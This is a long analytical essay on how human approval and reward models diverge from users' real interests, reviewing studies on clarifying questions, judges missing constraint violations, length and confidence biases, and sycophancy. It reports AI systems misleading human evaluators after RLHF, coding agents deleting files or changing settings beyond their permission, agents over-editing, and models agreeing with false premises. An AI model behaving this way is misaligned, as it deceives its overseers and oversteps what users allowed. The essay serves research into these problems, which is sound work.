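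Their definition also doesn't cover the minority in the earlier example. Average interest rose by 0.09β, so no reward hacking occurred overall. On the 5% of requests where interest fell, score and interest were negatively correlated from the start, so the score wasn't a correlated proxy there. Those users are worse off under moderate optimization, with a KL penalty and a reward model that predicts its raters well.

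## Requests whose wording differs from what the user needs

Approval and user interest often diverge on requests that look ordinary. The wording may omit something important, rest on a mistake, ask for a step that won't solve the problem, or set a limit that a more impressive answer would exceed.

| Request | Instruction target | Interest target | Typical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a function that tokenizes a text file" | Any working function | A question first, if a wrong guess would be costly | The function that looks most complete |
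| "Why does freezing chicken kill the bacteria in it?" | An explanation of how freezing kills them | A correction, since many survive and multiply after thawing | The correction if the rater knows or checks, otherwise the explanation |
| "How do I get the last three characters of a filename?" (the user wants the file extension) | A formula for the last three characters | A formula for the extension, which may be longer | The formula for three characters |
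| "Summarize this meeting in three sentences" | Three sentences | Usually three sentences | Sometimes a fuller summary that runs to five |

The last column is a guess about someone conscientious but busy.

Tokenizing means splitting text into words and punctuation marks. The first request doesn't say whether to keep capitals or punctuation, so a function that keeps them follows the instruction as well as one that drops them. Either follows it better than a clarifying question, which doesn't do the task yet.

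Approval of an answer to the freezing question depends on what the rater knows. Rules such as OpenAI's tell raters to reward an answer that corrects the user's mistake, but that helps only if the raters recognize the mistake. A user who gets the explanation without the correction may leave thawed chicken on the counter.

The filename request is accurate and clear. The obvious formula returns the last three characters, as requested, but for a file called report.docx those are "ocx". OpenAI's instruction to infer intent encourages raters to consider why anyone would want three characters, but only a rater who has worked with filenames is likely to guess that the user wants the file extension.

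A serious objection to departing from such a request is that the user may want only the answer. Their files may all have three-letter extensions, or they may have simplified the question on purpose. An assistant that second-guesses them will often be wrong, and it is patronizing even when it is right. Defining the user's interest by their own informed judgment partly answers this objection, because the short formula is then best for a user who would still want it after hearing about longer extensions. But the assistant has to guess what the user would want. Here it can avoid guessing by giving the formula and adding one sentence about longer extensions.

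With the three-sentence limit, only approval is likely to differ, because a rater may not count the sentences.

### Why answering at once beats asking

Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain request mean one thing by it and 40% mean another. A wrong guess costs the user five minutes, and answering a clarifying question costs half a minute. Guessing the more common meaning then costs an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes, so the assistant should ask. In general, asking is better when

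chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Raters who compare the two replies may not reach this result. The 60% who read the request the same way as the assistant see correct, finished work next to a question they consider unnecessary, so they choose the answer. Even if everyone else chooses the question, the answer wins 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. The score would be the same if a wrong guess wasted five hours, because the votes reflect how many people the guess was wrong for but not how much it harmed them.

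Real raters may favor the answer by more than this. In a single-turn comparison, they judge only the assistant's next reply, so they see the full benefit of the answer but not the better answer that a clarifying question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why chat models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. The bias doesn't come only from paid raters, since Meta found that models trained to predict a thumbs-up favored long answers over clarifying questions.

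### Labels that depend on later turns

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to let the conversation continue before labeling the first reply. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which annotators had recorded one or more acceptable answers. For each distinct answer, they simulated a user who had that answer in mind. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, the model answered, and the researchers checked whether the answer matched the one that user had in mind. They ranked clarifying questions by the share of simulated users who got a matching answer.

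They then trained three small language models on these rankings with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The test had 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 acceptable answers on average. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of expected answers a system gave with the share of its answers that were right.

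| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on demonstrations | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels from later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

For choosing which question to ask, labels from later answers beat the single-turn reward model, which judges only the next reply, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Every candidate in that comparison was a question, so the result doesn't show that single-turn judges rate answers above questions.

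Part of the gain probably comes from the experimental setup. Asking also helped on unambiguous questions, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users had seen the expected answer, and their replies could still contain hints after the researchers removed those that stated it outright. A real user who doesn't know the answer could offer less help.

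The system that chose whether to ask had a harder task. Its training also included direct answers, which were preferred over questions in a tie to discourage needless asking. It asked about 56% to 61% of the time. With Llama 2, its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognizing when a direct answer would do (61.9% against 55.4%).

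The way Zhang and colleagues combined the users' results also matters. Suppose two simulated users mean different things, a direct answer satisfies one of them, and a clarifying question leads both to the right answer. The question then wins, with a score of 100% to the direct answer's 50%. But if 60 out of 100 users had the common meaning and each voted for the better response, with ties going to the direct answer, the direct answer would again win by 60 to 40. Seeing the later turns is therefore not enough unless the label also takes into account the users whom the direct answer would have failed.

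### Rewarding whole conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply a similar idea to longer tasks. Another language model plays the user, with a goal it reveals only gradually, and continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average, over these continuations, of

task success − length penalty + interactivity score

Task success might mean that the final code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1, and an AI judge gives the interactivity score. Looking two turns ahead worked well enough to justify the extra computation.

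One of their examples is a request for a tokenizing function like the one above. In one reply, the model guessed and wrote a function that also lowercased the text and removed punctuation and common words such as "the". In the other, it asked which tokenizer the user wanted and how to handle errors. An AI judge of helpfulness scored the guess higher, apparently because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the guess was wrong and the question hadn't yet produced any code. The reward based on later turns was much higher for the question.

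Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared them with the same model prompted to ask questions. The version that interacted with simulated users during preference training solved 13.0% of coding tasks, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and its mathematics accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. Its documents also matched the target articles slightly better, scoring 36.8 rather than 35.0 on BLEU, which measures overlapping wording on a 100-point scale. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5%, which corresponds to absolute differences of about 2 to 4 points.

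The more persuasive evidence comes from a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and took 10.4% less time. Later in the conversation, ratings of the trained model rose while ratings of the original fell. Participants judged the assistant after finishing their own document, so their approval is closer to the user's interest than a stranger's rating of one reply. They also benefited directly from the time saved.

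The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a separate test of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it directly answered only 72.3% of unambiguous questions, down from 90.4%, so more than a quarter of users with a clear question would have to answer one first. No single habit of asking would suit every participant. One praised the original model because it "does exactly what I'm asking it to do", while another complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

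### Do judges notice broken constraints?

Whether an answer keeps to an explicit limit should be easier to judge than whether it satisfies an ambiguous request, because a judge can check the answer against the request's wording. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure whether reward models and AI judges make this check.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests precise instruction following with 160 requests. Each has a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, and four answers, only one of which obeys it. The best reward model in the published ranking chose the right answer 66.3% of the time, and many others did so between 37% and 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best model also scored 98.4% at telling a good answer from three that had drifted off topic, so it was far more reliable at rejecting off-topic answers than competent ones that broke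 a constraint.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of constraints, including tone and suitability for a situation. It has 842 instructions, each with up to eight answers from the same language model. People recorded which constraints each answer met, and one answer ranked above another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. The scores below are Kendall correlations, which are 1 when a judge's ranking matches the correct one, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

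| Judge | Checks each constraint from a list | Judges whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | Not measured |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Best dedicated reward model | Not applicable | 0.133 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.133 means ordering about 57% of pairs correctly, while 0.755 means about 88%. The reward model's figure is especially relevant to training because *IF-RewardBench* compares one model's answers to the same request, which are the answers RLHF reweights. Because the correlation is so weak, raising the reward model's score would do little to make a model follow a request's constraints.

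The situation may be worse when the answer that breaks a constraint is more impressive. To isolate instruction-following, Wen and colleagues removed pairs in which the less obedient answer had better style or writing. Their benchmark therefore tests whether judges notice violations, but doesn't measure whether judges would forgive one in an otherwise better answer. They also found that judging got harder when the answers came from stronger models, probably because those answers were better and more alike.

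Giving the judge a checklist helps, as the table shows, but *IF-RewardBench* still found AI judges much better at confirming that an answer met a constraint than at noticing when it didn't. Part of this gap comes from the measure used, which is usually lower for the rarer outcome. Violations were rarer here because the answers met 74.6% of the constraints. *SEQUOR* (2026), whose four candidate judges checked one constraint at a time, instead found violations easier to detect than compliance. Language models wrote its test answers, and violations written on purpose may be more obvious than accidental ones.

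Reward models still have trouble judging longer conversations. *CompliBench* (2026) tested them on dialogues in which an assistant had to follow a set of guidelines, such as those for an insurance business. One model with high accuracy on the guidelines detected fewer than half the violations. Another caught up to 96% of violations but had very low accuracy on the guidelines. No reward model judged more than 38% of the conversations correctly in any field. *CompliBench* attributes these results to the models having learned mostly from single-turn preferences.

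### Coding agents that do more than the user asked

Coding agents fill the gaps in a programmer's request by acting, for example by editing files or running commands. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions and had a language model find episodes in which the user objected to something the agent did. In 38% of the 16,118 episodes found, the agent broke an explicit constraint. It misread the user's intention in 27% and went beyond the scope of the request in 10%. An episode could belong to more than one category.

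In one session, a user asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In another, the user asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling. A missing detail in the request contributed to 44% of the misread intentions. These categories resemble the constraint and ambiguity cases in the first table, except that here the user has to undo the agent's work.

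Tang and colleagues counted only problems that users complained about in the conversation, so the percentages don't measure how often agents make these mistakes. Users can notice a broken rule more easily than unnecessary code buried in a large edit. The language model's labels matched experts' labels 82% of the time on average, but only 72% for the causes.

In a controlled test, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks in which they might delete unrelated files or change settings the user hadn't mentioned. Claude Code never went beyond what it was allowed to do when the request spelled this out, but it did so in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. People rarely list everything an agent should leave alone, so tests that spell out the limits may make agents look more restrained than they are in ordinary use.

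But a large edit isn't necessarily an overreach. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful changes by GitHub's Copilot agent, running 18 models. They undid each block of a change separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On a standard set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer might welcome.

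On average, 11% of the blocks of code in an agent's change were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' own changes. A stricter check also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developer's version. By that check, the agents' share of unneeded blocks was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers', so it is unclear whether agents write more unneeded code than people do. The unneeded code they do write usually matters, since 89% of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues checked changed how the program behaved.

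Agents can also make unnecessary changes because the user keeps asking for them. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examines repeated requests to refactor code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. Agents that had recognized the work as finished started editing again when asked, sometimes removing code they had added a few turns earlier. Following the instruction left the user with more code to review and maintain. An agent could instead say it sees nothing worth changing and let the user decide whether to insist.

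### Students who ask for the solution

A student practicing for a mathematics exam asks a chat model to solve a problem. A worked solution does what the student asked, and a rater who checks the mathematics should approve of it. But the student may learn more by struggling with the problem.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomized experiment ran in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions. One group practiced without AI, another used ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study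 Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports the results, shown here with the group without AI set to 100.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 148 | 83 |
| Hints only | 227 | About 100 |

From the practice results alone, both assistants would seem to have helped. But ordinary ChatGPT lowered students' test scores, and the assistant that gave hints neither lowered nor raised them. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students used the model as a "crutch" during practice.

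The students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Their approval at the end of a practice session would therefore have been a misleading label, even though they had made the requests themselves and seen the solutions.

This study covered one subject in one school, used a model from 2023, and didn't train a model on the students' ratings. It shows that an answer students ask for can leave them worse off, but not how often training rewards such answers. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a later working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. The paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed, and FutureEd cautions that it doesn't settle how widespread or harmful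 the habit is.

The autonomy objection is harder to answer here than in the filename example. Adding a sentence of advice to the solution won't work, because a student who has seen the solution has lost the chance to find it. But withholding it would be irritating and wrong for a student who has finished the problem and wants to check it, or for an adult who needs to know a loan payment. All three people might type the same words. A test score is also the school's measure of success, and a student who cares more about another subject may sensibly spend less effort on this one.

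The assistant could ask once whether the user wants to learn the method or just needs the result. It could also let students choose a hints-only mode before they start. If a student in that mode asks for the solution halfway through a hard problem, the assistant has two conflicting instructions from the same person, and refusing the second respects a choice the student made with the exam in mind.

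## Answers that look better than they are

Raters can catch a broken length limit by counting sentences, but they may have no practical way to catch a false claim. A rater with ten minutes can't read a sixty-page transcript, doesn't know which decisions matter to the user, and may know little about the subject. Any rater can, however, see at a glance whether an answer is long, tidy, fluent and confident.

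These traits are reasonable clues to an answer's quality, because people who understand a subject usually have more to say about it and organize it better. Problems arise when training rewards the traits themselves.

### How a clue to quality becomes a substitute for it

This can happen even if raters don't care about the clue. Suppose a developer collects how-to answers and pairs each good one with a poor one. 70% of the good answers use a numbered list, and 30% of the poor ones do.

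1. **Labels.** Raters ignore formatting and pick the good answer 80% of the time. When only one answer in a pair has a list, it is the good one in 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of cases. The answer with the list therefore wins 0.845 × 0.8 + 0.155 × 0.2 = 70.7% of the time.
2. **Reward model.** The reward model can't tell whether the advice works, but it easily recognizes a list. It learns to score answers with lists ln(0.707/0.293) = 0.88 points higher.
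3. **Optimization.** As before, a larger β means stronger optimization, and the exact solution for RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score) before rescaling. With β = 2, answers with lists gain a factor of e^(2 × 0.88) = 5.8 over the others. Their share rises from 50% to 85%, and the share of good answers rises from 50% to 64%. Users benefit, because lists and good advice still go together in the answers the model already tends to write.
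4. **Separation.** The chat model could instead learn to turn whatever it would have written into a list. Every answer then has one, and the average score rises by 0.44, compared with 0.31 in the previous step. But only half the answers are good, as at the start.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the last step but doesn't rule it out. Real training only approximates the exact solution, and adding a list is easier to learn than giving better advice. Once every answer had a list, new labels would stop favoring lists, but a reward model trained on the old labels would keep rewarding them.

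### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this for length. The study used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). Lengths are in tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes.

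| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and score, same request | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

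Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from length by grouping answers of similar length and checking whether RLHF raised scores within each group. On WebGPT, scores within groups hardly rose. The labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges liked the results about as much as those of ordinary RLHF. The judges may have been biased toward length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the model from padding its answers with repetition,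 so it had to write more descriptive ones.

Newer reward models depend less on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked. Across 64 answers to each request, the correlation between length and score had an average absolute value of 0.10, though the requests and models differed from those of 2023.

Some developers seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. The older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, so padding a correct solution could make them prefer the wrong one.

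### Confident wording

Length is at least easy to measure and correct for. Confidence is harder to deal with because it changes what raters notice.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality, while others marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors or misreported source material did.

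In a second experiment, the models received hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68.

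That correlation doesn't show that raters were fooled, since better answers may deserve more confidence. The comparison of errors is stronger evidence, though the researchers did the checking themselves and knew what they were testing. Their evidence about RLHF is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

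Fein and colleagues found the same preference in reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers and left others direct. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to leave out expressions of uncertainty, even though users need them to decide whether to check an answer.

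### Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. (This is a different group from the one behind *IF-RewardBench*.)

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

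For reading, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the students' checks had been about as simple as those tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
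| Reading, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the specialized reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result.

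After RLHF, the model that answered reading questions invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself partway through an argument. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the students checking it relied more on testing, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, a program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to recognize as wrong.

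Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions no longer came with enough of the story to answer them. The reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't have recognized a right answer. The chat model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

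Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, switched to a newer chat model and had it reason before answering, which raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Without the story but with the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, which suggests that access to the story mattered most. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. The code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

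Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

That is a fair description of many raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the chat model. In ordinary use, the chat model has the whole document and the rater has read only part of it, as with the sixty-page transcript. Neither reading experiment tests that combination. The programming task comes closer, because the model usually saw the whole problem while the reward depended on only two easy tests. The original study therefore shows that RLHF can make errors harder to catch when those errors don't lower the reward, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

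### Style biases in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can test whether a judge favors a trait or something that comes with it by rewriting an answer so that only the trait changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with four reward models and three AI judges, and asked people to compare some of the same pairs of answers. Overall, the models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, the rate exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness.

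They then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. A small preference in the labels had again become a much stronger one in the models. Across all the traits tested, the correlation averaged −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Some of the rewrites were extreme, though. One turned a sentence about healthy blood pressure into a remark about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which few people would prefer and few chat models would write unprompted.

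Estimates of length bias in AI judges conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released that year, and found almost no correlation (under 0.011) between their verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead padded answers with filler. Three judges, one of them a Llama model, tended to prefer the padded versions, Claude tended to prefer the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter version left out real content, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

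The padding test is more informative, because a lack of overall correlation with length doesn't distinguish a judge that likes complete answers but dislikes filler from one that ignores both. The near-zero figures also come from one benchmark and one set of instructions.

Length is one of many possible biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds and found that strong AI judges and reward models are still highly susceptible to several of them. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

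### Comparison sites and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. The voters judge answers to their own requests, but usually within a minute or two. In 2024 its operators introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in formatting)

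The formatting term stands for separate counts of headings, bold text and lists. Fitting the equation to the votes estimates how much style contributes, and the ranking then uses only the models' strengths. GPT-4o mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The adjustment covers only the traits in the equation, so a cheerful or confident tone can still win votes. The adjustment can also remove too much credit. If an answer is longer because it covers an important exception, some of the credit for the exception goes to length.

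In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, not the model people could download. The experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. LMArena published over 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. When the site tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

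Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the version was experimental, and tuning a chat model for pleasant conversation is legitimate. But the two versions ranked about thirty places apart, so developers could learn very little from the score about the model they could use. It's unclear how much of the gap came from style, because Meta didn't publish what else differed between the versions.

### How well do the remedies work?

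**Correcting the reward model** can help with simple traits such as length. Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the forum data, this produced shorter answers, which AI judges preferred to those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing. On the conversational data, the reward model still scored longer answers higher.

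Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled answer was marked as worse. The preference model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

Fein and colleagues corrected length bias in finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen solutions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing the bias did little to help the models recognize better answers.

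The same method worked better for hedging. After the correction, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher on the others. The models apparently contained some information about their own reliability, which their preference for confidence had obscured.

**Expert raters** know more but still need time. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were experienced readers and programmers, and RLHF still made them less accurate. The correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Paying a specialist to spend three minutes on an answer may therefore achieve less than paying a competent reader to spend an hour, at least when the evidence is in a document anyone can read. Specialists matter more when the evidence isn't in the document, as with a drug interaction.

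**Tools for checking** depend on how people use them. The students could run the programs, but they tried only a few simple tests, which missed the errors. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance for evaluators, such as models that write critiques or test cases, haven't checked whether it helps people catch subtle, misleading errors.

**Automatically verified rewards** don't depend on a rater's impression. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. But automatic checks help only as far as they cover what the user needs. The faulty programming reward was also automatic, and it was based on accurate results from real tests, but only from the two easiest ones.

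### When presentation helps the reader

Headings, lists and extra detail are often useful. A worried person following first-aid instructions is better off with numbered steps than a paragraph, and a longer answer may include a warning that a shorter one omits. If raters prefer them for good reasons, removing that preference would harm users.

Some of the evidence supports this. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People mostly chose it too, and the models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of those pairs, so the first figure makes the bias look more serious than it is. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, so even technical wording can be a real sign of accuracy.

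A reward model that matches people's preferences has been shown only to have learned what people approve of. Everyone could prefer lists even if lists didn't help anyone act on the advice. Finding out whether a format is useful or only looks good requires measuring what readers can do after reading the answer.

Researchers could prepare two versions of the meeting summary, one accurate and one with the invented budget decision, each in plain and polished form. Managers would each read one of the four and then say what the team had decided and how sure they were. If polish helps, managers who read the accurate summary should answer faster or more correctly when it is polished. If polish also makes managers surer of the invented decision, it makes the error more dangerous, and a developer would have to weigh that against the benefit. These effects could differ by trait. Headings might only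 help people find the budget item, while a confident tone might only make a false statement about it more believable.

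## Answers that agree with the user

An answer doesn't have to be well written to convince a user of a false claim they already believe. Someone who asks why freezing chicken kills the bacteria in it, for example, will probably accept even a plainly written explanation that repeats this mistake.

The right answer usually agrees with the user. People who say that their manager reads only short messages, or that their code worked yesterday, are usually right. An assistant that disputed every premise would be tiresome and mostly wrong. When the premise is sound, an answer that accepts it follows the instruction, pleases the rater and helps the user.

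As with numbered lists, this alone can teach a reward model to favor agreement, even if raters care only about accuracy. Suppose the user's premise is sound in 90% of requests, and each pair of answers has one that accepts the premise and one that disputes it. If raters pick the accurate answer 80% of the time, the agreeing answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons.

A reward model that could detect false premises would score agreement ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points higher when the premise is sound and 1.39 points lower when it is false. One that couldn't would score agreement ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 points higher in both cases. If the starting model accepts false premises half the time, RLHF with the second reward model raises that rate to 74% at β = 1 and 89% at β = 2. Real reward models detect some false premises, so the effect should be weaker on well-known mistakes. It would be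 stronger if raters found agreement kind or shared the mistake.

The number of agreeing answers is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy unless someone checks the users' claims. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first label each claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. They count agreement as a failure only when the claim needed correction or qualification. They also warn that training on a dataset full of valid claims can teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even if the agreement was rewarded for good reasons.

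### What raters prefer

An early attempt to find out what preference labels reward came from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, empathy and closeness to the user's views. A regression then predicted the worker's choice:

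log-odds of preferring answer 1 = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer 1 has more of the trait, −1 if answer 2 does, and 0 if they have it equally. Each α is the weight that best fits the choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single trait changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive traits, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. Because the regression holds the other traits fixed, it shows that workers tended to prefer the answer that agreed with the user when GPT-4 rated two answers equally truthful. That preference could be a good one where the user was right or the question was a matter of taste.

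Sharma and colleagues ran a separate test on 266 misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as strong as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access and were judging someone else's request, also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The bare correction may therefore have scored poorly largely because it was curt, rather than because it disagreed with the user.

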